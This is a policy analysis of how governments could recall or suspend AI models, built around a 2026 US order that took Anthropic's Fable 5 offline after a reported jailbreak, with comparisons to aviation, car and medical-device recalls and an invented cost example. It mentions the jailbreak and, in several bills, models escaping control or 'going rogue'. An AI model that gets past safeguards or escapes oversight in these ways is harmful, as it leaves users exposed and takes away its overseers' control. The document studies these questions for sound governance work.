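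Critics mostly accepted that the government should have the power to block unsafe models. Anthropic wrote as much on the night of the shutdown, provided the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and Amodei had called for such a power in an essay days earlier. They objected that Lutnick had used it without any of the usual limits. The FDA must give a manufacturer a chance to consult with it before ordering the company to stop distributing a device. The FAA's 2019 order grounding the 737 MAX was immediate and open-ended, like Lutnick's, but the agency published it and told airlines how to challenge it in court. Lutnick sent a private letter that applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

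Two Democrats and two Republicans in the U.S. House of Representatives objected to the order in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked twelve questions, including whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and what it would take to lift the order. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for emerging technologies. Anthropic had to negotiate its return without published answers to most of these questions. Italy's data protection authority, by contrast, had given OpenAI a list of conditions within two weeks.

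Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order might make AI labs less open with the government about their models. That seems a real danger, because Anthropic had let officials test Fable 5 before release, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the officials had approved it, but the order still came three days later. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

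Kessler told the committee that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security", and pointed to a 2 June executive order that lets developers volunteer new models for government testing before release. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company take part, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer that heard that answer would probably not consider the testing voluntary.

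## Legal powers to withdraw an AI model

Lutnick had to rely on export law because no US statute provides for recalling a dangerous AI model. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 includes a recall power, which the EU could begin enforcing on 2 August 2026. Members of Congress have proposed several similar powers for the US, but none had become law by early December.

### The European Union's AI Act

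The Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the companies that provide these models, mostly through its AI Office. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they are capable enough to harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

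Four articles contain the main enforcement powers:

| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and other information | To check whether a provider is complying |
| 92 | Evaluate the model itself, through an API or with its source code | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Where "necessary and appropriate" |
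| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | If it deliberately or negligently breaks the rules, or refuses information, access or a required measure |

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission "request" that a provider reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. A provider that refuses can be fined, so the request is effectively an order. The Commission can request risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall has no such condition, so read literally, the article sets a lower bar for the harshest measures. A court would probably demand more evidence, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate, but how much a recall needs will remain uncertain until a provider challenges one.

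Under the Act, a recall means getting a system back from the organisations using it, taking it out of service, or disabling its use. This definition suits hosted models well, and Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 would count as a recall. A withdrawal means stopping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Strictly, both definitions apply to AI "systems", the products built around a model, and the Act has no separate definitions for models. Neither measure can work on downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

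### Talks before orders

The AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with a provider before it demands information, asks for access or requires a measure. If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make its commitments legally binding and close the matter. Such commitments resemble the consent decrees that the FDA negotiates with device makers, but no judge has to approve them. If the Commission wrote them precisely, they would also have been a better way to settle the June dispute than Anthropic's vague promises to the Commerce Department.

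A provider normally gets at least 10 working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure. In an urgent case, the Commission can act first and hear the provider afterwards. The provider can then challenge the measure in the EU's courts, but this doesn't automatically suspend it. Article 93 doesn't limit how long a restriction may last, and it doesn't require the Commission to set conditions for the model's return or consider what users who depend on the model would do without it.

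The fine may be too small to force a very profitable company out of the market. A provider that earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU would lose far more by leaving for a year than by paying a single fine of 3% of its turnover. It could in theory pay the fine and stay in the market, but the Commission could then open another case, and few large companies would want to defy it openly.

The Commission has sent its first requests for information, and on 11 September 2026 it said that it could recall models. It does not seem to have restricted, withdrawn or recalled one since. This is unsurprising after four months, because a request for information normally starts a long procedure. Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT suggests that a national privacy regulator might act sooner than the Commission in an emergency involving personal data.

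### What US authorities can do now

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to submit new frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time, for a voluntary 30-day government review (Bloomberg Government, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

In practice the administration has more influence than that suggests. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI executives signed a safety accord with Trump on 29 September. A White House task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which describes a proposal to license new models as putting the administration's current approach into law. Developers have good reason to cooperate after what happened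 to Anthropic, but an informal system gives them no statutory test to meet and no obvious decision to appeal.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes their common features as transparency duties, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, and liability caps of between $1 million and $3 million. California's law, SB 53, gives a developer 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if somebody is in imminent danger. These laws help officials learn about a dangerous model, but officials would need some other power to stop it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around safety frameworks that developers write and publish themselves, and the state laws fit that consensus.

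Some states want to go further. Lau and colleagues report that Florida has asked for OpenAI to be barred from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. California legislators introduced a package of bills on 7 December that would require emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI and temporarily ban self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). A shutdown plan is useful whoever orders the shutdown, because the developer has to work out in advance how to cut off the model and whom that would affect.

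### An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act*, as Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House in July 2026, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk, present or impending, that the model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

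The procedure has four stages:

1. **Provisional order.** The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too imminent, the Secretary can skip this, but must explain why in writing and offer the chance promptly afterwards. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lapses within 45 days.
2. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must reach a decision within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
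3. **Final order.** This requires a full written finding. It lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding based on the facts at that time.
4. **Court review.** The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Every order must state the criteria for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. If the developer applies to have the order lifted, the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

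Violating an American order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could mean up to 10 years in prison. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of annual revenue, which is $150 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. The American penalty would exceed that amount after 15 days.

The protections for developers are limited. "Adequate evidence" is a loose standard, and the Secretary who issued the order also decides the hearing or picks the officer who conducts it. Courts can't review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional claims. The June shutdown of Fable 5 lasted 19 days, so all of it could have taken place under a provisional order that no judge examined. A carmaker, by contrast, can make NHTSA prove its case in court. The Secretary also wouldn't have to publish the provisional order, though Congress would get a copy within three days.

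### Would the bill have prevented the June order?

Lutnick would have had to show that Amazon's jailbreak created a material risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. That would have been very hard, on Anthropic's account of the evidence. He would also have had to give written reasons and say what Anthropic needed to do.

Anthropic's main defence, that other public models could do the same things, might have been weaker than one would expect. The bill excludes information that is publicly accessible in a similar form, but only from sources other than foundation models, the broad category that includes Claude and its rivals. Anthropic could still have argued that help available from GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7 was already "publicly available" under another part of the definition. Disregarding other foundation models makes some sense, since otherwise each developer could excuse a dangerous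 model by pointing to the others. But an order against a single model does little good if anyone can get the same answer from a competitor's, and the bill doesn't require the Secretary to consider that.

The bill would also bar any federal official, including the president, from using another law to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This would rule out some uses of export controls, but perhaps not the one in June, because Lutnick's letter emphasised the diversion of the models to foreign military intelligence. A future Secretary could cite the same reason and claim that the bar doesn't apply.

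The bill doesn't require the Secretary to find out who relies on a model or what they would use instead. The Secretary could limit an order to particular people, purposes or ways of reaching the model, and so leave it running for hospitals or for an approved list of security firms. Outside assessors apply a standard to the largest developers that weighs benefits against risks, but the emergency test covers only the risk. That may be deliberate, since officials facing a possible mass-casualty attack won't have time to survey customers. But the bill could require them to consider who depends on the model before they issue a final order, when they have had up to 45 days.

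### Three bills compared

Representative Lori Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act in November. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision extended the bill to risks from AI that improves itself and made the federal rules a minimum for the states. The July version would have blocked state laws like California's, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have circulated a draft of the SAFE AI Act, whose only Republican backer is Maloy.

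| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary |
| Before release | Developer publishes a report on the model | Developer needs approval | Model must meet government safety standards |
| Who tests | Licensed independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company |
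| Test for stopping a model | Imminent catastrophic risk (July text) | Developer must obtain approval | Unacceptable danger before release; "serious and immediate danger" for emergency action |
| Emergency action | Provisional order of up to 45 days (July text) | Government can block dangerous models | Power to halt models almost as soon as the Act passes |

Hashim and colleagues call SAFE AI the strongest of the three. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, a long time in this field. The emergency power would exist before the government had the new tests and standards to guide its use.

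MONITOR would change who bears the burden of proof. Under a licensing system, the developer must satisfy the regulator before release, as Boeing must with a new airliner, while under an emergency order the government must justify stopping a model. A licence would have been less help with Fable 5's jailbreak, because officials had tested the model before release and learned of the problem two days after release.

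The comparison by Hashim and colleagues doesn't cover appeals or users who depend on a model. The SAFE AI sponsors promise "due process" and describe their emergency authority as targeted, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Appeals would also be important under MONITOR, because a regulator that takes months to decide an application can do as much damage as one that refuses it.

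Another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced models. The Homeland Security Department could order them to use it after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House committee that handles much technology law, has also backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026). Developers mostly have this ability already for models they host, since Anthropic cut off all its customers within hours. It is less certain for copies on systems the developer can't reach, such as the ones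 Anthropic supplied to the Pentagon.

### Which of the older levers exist for AI

Regulators of aircraft, cars and medical devices rely on six main levers. AI regulators have some of them, mostly in Europe:

| Lever | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to sell | None for general-purpose models | None in law |
| Knowledge of where the product is used | A list of models with systemic risk, but not of their users | None |
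| Compulsory incident reports | For models with systemic risk | Under state laws |
| Inspectors and testing | Commission can demand access to a model | Voluntary review |
| Penalties | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Capped at $1 million to $3 million under the three state laws |
| Control of future output | Commission can restrict a model's availability | Export controls, with doubtful legal support |

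Incident reports and access for testing are the easiest powers to transfer to AI, because a developer holds most of the evidence and can send it to a regulator without changing its product. They also make every other power more useful. The FRONTIER Act would add outside assessments of the largest developers at least every six months. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary.

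Because Boeing needs a production certificate, the FAA could put pressure on the company without grounding all its aircraft. An AI regulator that cannot attach conditions to a licence has fewer ways to apply steady pressure, so it may have to choose between requesting voluntary action and shutting a model down.

Nobody keeps a register of which organisations use which model, so the Commerce Department had no list of the hospitals, banks or software firms that would lose Fable 5. A complete register would be expensive and would worry people who value their privacy. Requiring developers and cloud resellers to record only their safety-critical customers would be cheaper and would cover the people a sudden withdrawal could hurt most.

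### The case for a recall power

The US government has already taken an AI model offline without a recall law, so rejecting such a law would not stop the government from withdrawing models. Officials would instead stretch laws meant for other purposes, with few rules on evidence, notice or the conditions for returning a model to service. A recall statute could set those rules, and a developer could rely on them in court.

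Developers also have strong reasons to underestimate problems in their own models, because every day a model is offline costs them money and helps their competitors. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs said when she released the outline of SAFE AI. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, makes a related argument about independent monitors inside AI companies: some companies support the idea, but only a law can bind the rest.

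The FDA's record suggests that the government might seldom need to use a recall power. A developer that knew a shutdown order was possible would have more reason to offer a narrower restriction itself.

### The case against it

Officials may not know enough to use the power to withdraw a model well. Withdrawing a widely used model because of a false alarm would immediately harm the people who depend on it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a pre-release testing requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools. The same is true of a recall. The paper also suggests that, with roughly five frontier developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

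A government could also use a recall power for political ends. A federal judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in the Pentagon dispute, and all three bills give the power to a department run by a political appointee. The FAA's Administrator is a political appointee too, but the FAA has engineers with decades of experience and an accident record that outsiders can check. A Commerce Secretary would be much less constrained when assessing a secret jailbreak.

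If any discovery could lead to a shutdown, developers might look less hard for dangers or write less down. Incident-reporting duties and penalties for misleading the regulator would reduce this problem but not remove it, since a company can't report a flaw it has avoided finding. Another problem is that a recall power would bind an American developer of a hosted model but not somebody abroad running a downloaded one, so some of the users it cut off would move to models the government can't control.

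A badly written law could weaken the government's powers. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October, and Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. Congress has also struggled to agree on binding rules. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September.

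The case for a statutory power is stronger, mainly because most of these objections apply more strongly to the powers officials already use. Without a required finding, officials can more easily misuse a power for political ends or act on poor evidence. The objections do count against parts of the present bills. A judge should be able to review a provisional order within days, since even a short shutdown can do lasting damage to a company and its customers. Someone outside the Commerce Department should also check the technical evidence, which is feasible with only about five frontier developers.

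## What the cases share and where the comparison with AI fails

Regulators of aircraft, medical devices and cars regularly have to weigh the harm of withdrawing a product against the harm of leaving it in use, usually without a formula. The FRONTIER Act would not require officials to weigh these harms for AI models. The table compares these regulators' decisions with decisions about AI models on the five questions from the opening section.

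| Case | Evidence | Scope | Notice | Substitutes | Conditions of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Two similar crashes | Every MAX | None | Older airliners | New software and pilot training, specified later |
| 737 MAX 9, 2024 | One blown-out panel | Aircraft with the same plug | None | Other airliners | An approved inspection |
| Airbus A320, 2025 | One sudden drop, then simulator tests | Aircraft with one software version | About a day | The same aircraft, after a few hours' work | The previous software |
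| MD-11, 2025 | One crash | Every MD-11 | None | Other cargo jets | New parts, after six months |
| Philips machines, 2021 | Complaints and foam tests | 15 million machines | None | Too few | Repair or replacement |
| Duodenoscopes, from 2015 | Outbreaks of infection | Warnings, then gradual replacement | Years | More harmful procedures | Never withdrawn at once |
| Pacemakers, 2017 | A demonstrated attack | 465,000 US implants | Until the next clinic visit | Surgery | Never withdrawn |
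| Waymo on freeways, 2026 | Cars entering closed lanes | Freeway driving only | None | City streets | Evidence of safe behaviour |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | A data leak | One country | None | Copilot, VPNs | Seven listed measures |
| Fable 5, 2026 | One reported jailbreak | Every user worldwide | None | Opus 4.8 and rival models | A new classifier and vague commitments |

The four aircraft groundings lasted longer when more people had died, but with only four cases, that may be a coincidence. The lack of an approved repair better explains the two long groundings. Regulators who left a product in use usually did so mainly because the substitute was worse.

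Fable 5 is an odd case. Users had good substitutes, so the withdrawal caused fairly little disruption, but it was also the widest in the table and had some of the thinnest public evidence behind it.

### Weighing the two harms

A regulator can write the choice as two sums:

harm from continuing = exposure × rate of harm × severity × share that interim measures fail to prevent

harm from stopping = (dependent users × loss per day × days out × share that substitutes fail to cover) + harm that the substitutes cause

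Exposure is the number of times people use the product before somebody fixes it. An interim measure is anything that reduces the harm in the meantime, such as a warning or an extra check.

Heart specialists have made this comparison using data. When a manufacturer warns that a type of pacemaker or implanted defibrillator may fail, doctors can replace the device or keep monitoring the patient. *Management of recalled pacemakers and implantable cardioverter-defibrillators*, a decision analysis, found that the right choice depends mainly on how often the device fails and what happens when it does. For patients who can't do without their pacemaker, a failure rate above 0.3% justified replacement in most situations. The threshold for defibrillators was about 3%, probably because a broken one does no harm until the patient has a deadly heart rhythm and needs a shock. That threshold fell to about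 1% when replacement surgery was very safe or the patient's risk of a fatal rhythm was very high.

Replacing recalled defibrillators did a lot of harm in practice. *Complications associated with implantable cardioverter-defibrillator replacement in response to device advisories* (2006) surveyed 17 Canadian centres with 2,915 patients who had recalled defibrillators. Doctors replaced the devices in 533 patients, of whom 43 had complications, 31 needed another operation and two died. The recalled faults caused three known malfunctions among all 2,915 patients, none of which hurt anyone. Replacement may have prevented a few more malfunctions, but the known faults did much less harm than the replacements.

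Krahn, Skanes and colleagues (2007) used data from the same centres to estimate five-year survival at 60.38% with replacement and 60.66% without it. The difference is 28 deaths per 10,000 patients, small enough that a modest change in the risk of either option could reverse the result.

Doctors had no agreed threshold at the time for replacing recalled devices. Patient Care Online cites a 2006 European survey in which individual doctors replaced anywhere from none to all of their patients' recalled devices. Without a threshold, officials deciding whether to withdraw an AI model would probably be just as inconsistent.

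### An invented example

Suppose 500 hospitals use a hosted model to check prescriptions, and 10,000 firms use it to maintain software. A new fault makes it miss some dangerous doses and leave security holes in some code. The figures in this example are invented, and injuries are valued in dollars so that one total can cover both groups.

- **Continuing.** Hospitals make 100,000 checks a day. One in 500,000 leads to a serious injury, valued at $1 million, so the harm is $200,000 a day. Firms make 200,000 code repairs a day. One in 10,000 leaves a hole that costs $40,000, which adds $800,000 a day. Extra checks by staff prevent half of all this harm, leaving $500,000 a day.
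- **Stopping.** Losing the model costs each hospital $2,000 a day and each firm $100, or $2 million a day altogether. An older model covers 90% of that, leaving $200,000. The older model's own mistakes in hospitals cost another $100,000 a day. Changing over causes $2 million of errors and extra work, split equally between hospitals and firms.

In the first row, the developer needs 20 days to fix the fault. Each of the next four rows changes one assumption.

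| Assumption | Harm from continuing | Harm from stopping | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $10 million | $8 million | Withdraw |
| Fallback covers only 60% of the loss | $10 million | $20 million | Leave in use |
| Fix takes 5 days | $2.5 million | $3.5 million | Leave in use |
| Rate of harm is ten times higher | $100 million | $8 million | Withdraw |
| Rate of harm is ten times lower | $1 million | $8 million | Leave in use |

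Withdrawal is the better choice only if the older model used as a fallback covers more than 85% of the loss, and few organisations could say today whether their own fallback would cover 85% or 60%.

A longer repair can strengthen the case for withdrawal, because the faulty model keeps doing harm for as long as it stays in use. In this example, the loss from changing over is the same however long the repair takes, so a repair of more than ten days favours withdrawal. The answer could reverse if hospital staff could cover for the model for a week but not for a month, because the daily loss from being without it would then rise.

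Uncertainty about the rate of harm matters most. If officials think the three rates in the table are equally likely, the average harm from continuing is $37 million, nearly all of it from the worst case, so they should withdraw the model even with the poor fallback. But there is a two-thirds chance that this will turn out to have been a mistake. Measuring the rate quickly would therefore be valuable, although leaving the model running for three days of tests would cause $15 million of harm in the worst case.

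The totals also leave out a cheaper option, which is to cut off the software firms but not the hospitals. Over 20 days, continuing costs the hospitals $2 million and stopping costs them $5 million. For the firms, continuing costs $8 million and stopping costs $3 million. Cutting off only the firms therefore costs $5 million in total, less than either choice in the first row.

The example probably overestimates how much harm extra checks by staff would prevent. The National Academies warned in their review of the FAA's risk method that ignoring links between failures can lead to underestimating risk. Suppose the model misses one dangerous dose in 100 and a pharmacist misses one in 20. If their mistakes are independent, one dangerous dose in 2,000 gets past both. But a pharmacist who has learned to trust the model might miss a quarter of the doses it wrongly passes, in which case one in 400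 gets past both. Extra checks may therefore prevent much less than half the harm.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Fast Company's *You can't recall AI like a defective drug* argues that drug regulation is a poor template for regulating AI. Bringing a new drug to market costs an average of $1.1 billion, so regulators deal with fairly few companies, and they can stop a physical product at a factory or warehouse. Anyone who has an AI model's parameters can copy them for almost nothing. Even when a model is hosted, others can reproduce some of its abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The article says that three Chinese labs used 24,000 accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose.

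Most users of a hosted model have no copy of it and don't intend to make one. The provider can cut all of them off within hours, while carmakers were still looking for Takata airbags years after the recall. Distillation, which means training another model on the first one's outputs, takes time and produces a different model, which may not have the same fault.

The objection is much stronger for open-weight models. A hospital running a downloaded model would probably act on a warning, and a cloud company could stop offering the model to its customers, but neither step would stop a hostile user who had a copy. Car owners can ignore a recall too, but an unrepaired airbag mainly endangers the people in that car, while someone with a copied model could use it to attack strangers anywhere.

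### Faults that come in degrees

Mechanics can see whether a door plug has its four bolts, but a model's safeguards work only most of the time, and a prompt that fails once may succeed on the next try. Anthropic argued on the night of the shutdown that perfect resistance to jailbreaks probably isn't possible for any developer, and that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would therefore stop nearly all new releases. The repair, a new classifier, blocks nearly all attempts with the known technique but not every one.

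Anthropic is right that a regulator can't demand perfection, but regulators of other products seldom do. The FAA's guidelines allow some risk, and even the newer duodenoscopes aren't always free of bacteria. An AI regulator could run a fixed set of attacks on a model many times, set a maximum success rate and compare the result with those of other models.

Faults in a hosted model may be easier to reproduce than faults in a machine, because the developer can run the same version on a recorded request thousands of times. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, partly to study jailbreaks. Engineers investigating the JetBlue incident could not replay the fault this way, because a flipped bit in a flight computer may leave little trace. Choosing which attacks to test is harder than reproducing a fault, because a model that resists every known technique may still fail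 against a new one.

### Rivals with the same fault

Withdrawing one model does little good if its users move to another with the same fault, as Anthropic argued about Fable 5.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes. They compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had made them. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A customer who kept one as a backup for the other would have had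 almost no protection against its mistakes.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found something similar in forecasts. On 568 questions about future events, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Some of the models may have seen some of the answers in training, which makes these figures less reliable.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that any such finding depends on which models and questions researchers include, and on how much agreement they expect from independent models. For example, even unrelated models may give the same wrong answer to a misleading question. Kim and colleagues and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* tested knowledge and forecasting, so their results are only indirect evidence that models share jailbreaks or other dangerous faults.

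Regulators in older industries have also dealt with shared faults, as when duodenoscopes from all three manufacturers spread infections. When AI models share a fault, a regulator should usually apply the same restriction to all of them or leave them all in use. Withdrawing one still makes sense if it is much easier to exploit than the rest. A shared fault increases the harm to expect from substitutes, so officials should test the likely ones before they issue an order.

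### Attackers

Unlike metal fatigue, attackers can respond to a regulator's decisions by looking for a way around a repair or switching to another model.

US car regulators have been reluctant to use recalls against crime. Thieves learned from social media how to steal certain Hyundais and Kias that lacked an immobiliser, a device that stops the engine from starting without the right key. NOLN's *NHTSA Won't Recall Theft-Prone Kias and Hyundais* (2023) reports that 18 attorneys general called for a recall, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) replied that the cars didn't meet the criteria. According to Fortune (2023), the agency regarded the thefts as a criminal matter for the police. The carmakers still offered a software update for about 8.3 million cars, but it didn't carry the reporting duties and close monitoring of a recall.

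The FDA treated the pacemakers' security flaw differently. It counted Abbott's update as a recall, even though the flaw could do harm only if an attacker exploited it. The FDA's approach suits AI better because a developer can improve a model's safeguards for every user at once, while the police have to find attackers one at a time, often in other countries.

Attackers make the calculation harder because, as with the pacemakers, past incidents are a poor guide to the future rate of harm. Officials can only estimate that rate roughly, from how easy the attack is and how much it helps the attacker.

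### Falling back on an older model

An airline that replaces a MAX with an older 737 gets an aircraft with a decades-long record, whereas an AI model's predecessor may have been in use for only a few months. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that people find ways to get more out of a model after its release, such as connecting it to new tools. An older model inside new agent software is therefore partly untested, whatever its record as a chatbot. Its safeguards may also be weaker against recent attacks.

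Still, the older model usually has a longer record than its replacement, and it can build that record quickly. In the invented example, hospitals would make 18 million checks in six months, which is plenty of evidence if somebody records the mistakes. Fast Company argues that AI develops too fast for drug-style approval, noting that Anthropic shipped two major Claude releases within ten weeks. That speed can help in a withdrawal, because the previous model is probably still running and many customers remember how to use it.

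### Many sectors and no single regulator

One model may serve hospitals, banks and software firms, which answer to different regulators or to none. Within days of the June shutdown, the customer-service trade publication CXM (2026) was advising call-centre managers on what to do. No agency understands all these uses. Many companies also used Takata's airbags, but only in cars, so NHTSA could set the order of repairs for everyone.

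One authority could decide whether the model is dangerous, while each sector's regulator advises on exemptions and substitutes for its own users. The FDA, for example, knows far more about hospitals than the Commerce Department does. In an emergency there would be no time to consult every regulator, so the central authority would have to act first and consider exemptions over the following days.

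### Why regulators act too late or too early

In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting use a mathematical model to study how regulators make mistakes when approving new products. In the model, a firm knows more about its product than the regulator does. The firm can run tests that the regulator sees, apply for approval or give up. The regulator learns from the test results and from when the firm applies. It can deter firms from submitting the worst products, but it can't reliably screen out those just below its standard, so it approves some bad ones. These mistakes are more likely with large firms, which can run tests cheaply, when testing is short, and with small firms when testing is long. The researchers found support for this pattern in 25 years of FDA drug approvals.

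AI regulators are in a worse position than the regulator this theory describes, because a developer can run tests that they never see. The theory is also about approvals, whereas a regulator considering a withdrawal has to judge a product that people already depend on.

Regulators can approve a bad product, but they can also reject or delay a good one. Carpenter and Ting give an example of each mistake. The painkiller Vioxx reached the market and, according to an FDA scientist, caused between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths. Critics blamed the late arrival of beta-blockers, a type of heart drug, for more than 10,000 American deaths a year, though Carpenter and Ting know of no study that confirms the estimate. An article from the Cato Institute (2016), a libertarian think tank, argues that the harm from withheld drugs is "usually a media non-event" and that companies hesitate to antagonise the FDA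 by complaining. If so, officials have more reason to fear approving a bad drug than delaying a good one.

A withdrawal can reverse these incentives. People who lose a product they already use know what they have lost, and GPT-4o's users got it back within days by protesting, but the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that a model helped the attacker. Officials are therefore likely to act too late on a popular model whose harms are hard to trace, much as the FDA was slow to warn about duodenoscopes. With a new model that few people depend on, a single alarming demonstration may lead them to act too early, which is what happened with the June order on Anthropic's account.

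A frightening fault can also provoke too strong a response. *Managing patients with advisory defibrillator leads* describes the case of the Accufix, a wire connecting an implant to the heart, which contained a part that could break. Complications from the response to the warning killed more patients than the broken part injured.

Political pressure can work against a withdrawal or in favour of one, since a government may protect a company it wants to succeed or punish one that has criticised it. Officials who depend on the company for data will act too late if the data understate a danger, and may act too early if they distrust data that are accurate. Independent tests would reduce both mistakes, as would a threshold that officials published before the dispute began.

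### Ways to reduce disruption

Partial restriction is usually the best first step, because it limits how many people lose anything. One of the simplified examples in the FDA's 2016 guidance on faulty devices concerns a coated implant that reduced blood clots by more than 80%. Three of about 3,000 implants had malfunctioned, without serious injury, and removing the product would have cancelled hundreds of surgeries. Patients in a sample had said they would generally still prefer the device. The manufacturer proposed to warn doctors and keep monitoring the implants while it looked for a long-term solution, and the FDA judged the benefits high and the added risk low. An AI developer could ask its safety-critical customers within a day whether they would still prefer to use a faulty model.

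**Exemptions for critical users** work only if someone has listed those users beforehand. Developers could ask customers to register uses where suddenly losing the model could injure people, and check those accounts more carefully, since attackers would want to take them over. An exemption makes sense for a hospital if the fault concerns cyberattacks, but not if the model gives the hospital dangerous advice.

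**Tested fallbacks** are mostly the customer's responsibility. After the June order, the consultancy Gartner advised companies to choose a fallback according to the risk of each task, and not to rely on Anthropic's automatic switch to another model. A hospital could send 1% of its prescription checks to the fallback every day and compare the answers, which would reveal shared errors and keep staff familiar with the older tool. O'Brien and colleagues add that for some tasks, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, limiting the AI model's role from the start is safer than relying on a fallback.

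Staged notice suits faults that hurt users by accident. The developer can stop new sign-ups on the first day, switch off the riskiest features next and give users who rely on the model for critical work a few more days to move to another one. Staged notice suits jailbreaks less well, because a public deadline gives attackers a hint that a flaw exists and a reason to exploit it quickly. In that case the developer could privately warn the users with critical work and cut off everyone else at once.

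A developer can take all four measures faster if it has decided in advance what will trigger them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest, for instance, that evidence of somebody using a model to design a dangerous new pathogen should lead to an emergency meeting. The developer would then keep the model running only for safety-critical users and move everyone else to the previous model. They also describe Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line. An AI company could let many employees impose a brief, limited restriction, which would do little harm if they were wrong, and leave the decision on a full shutdown to senior managers.

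Their paper also describes how drug companies paused Covid-19 vaccine and drug trials when a participant fell ill. An independent safety board investigated and recommended whether to restart the trial, keep it stopped or resume it slowly with more tests, and regulators reviewed its advice. A model could likewise return to a small group first and then to everyone. But the process can be slow for a product used in many countries. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa and Britain to continue one of its trials.
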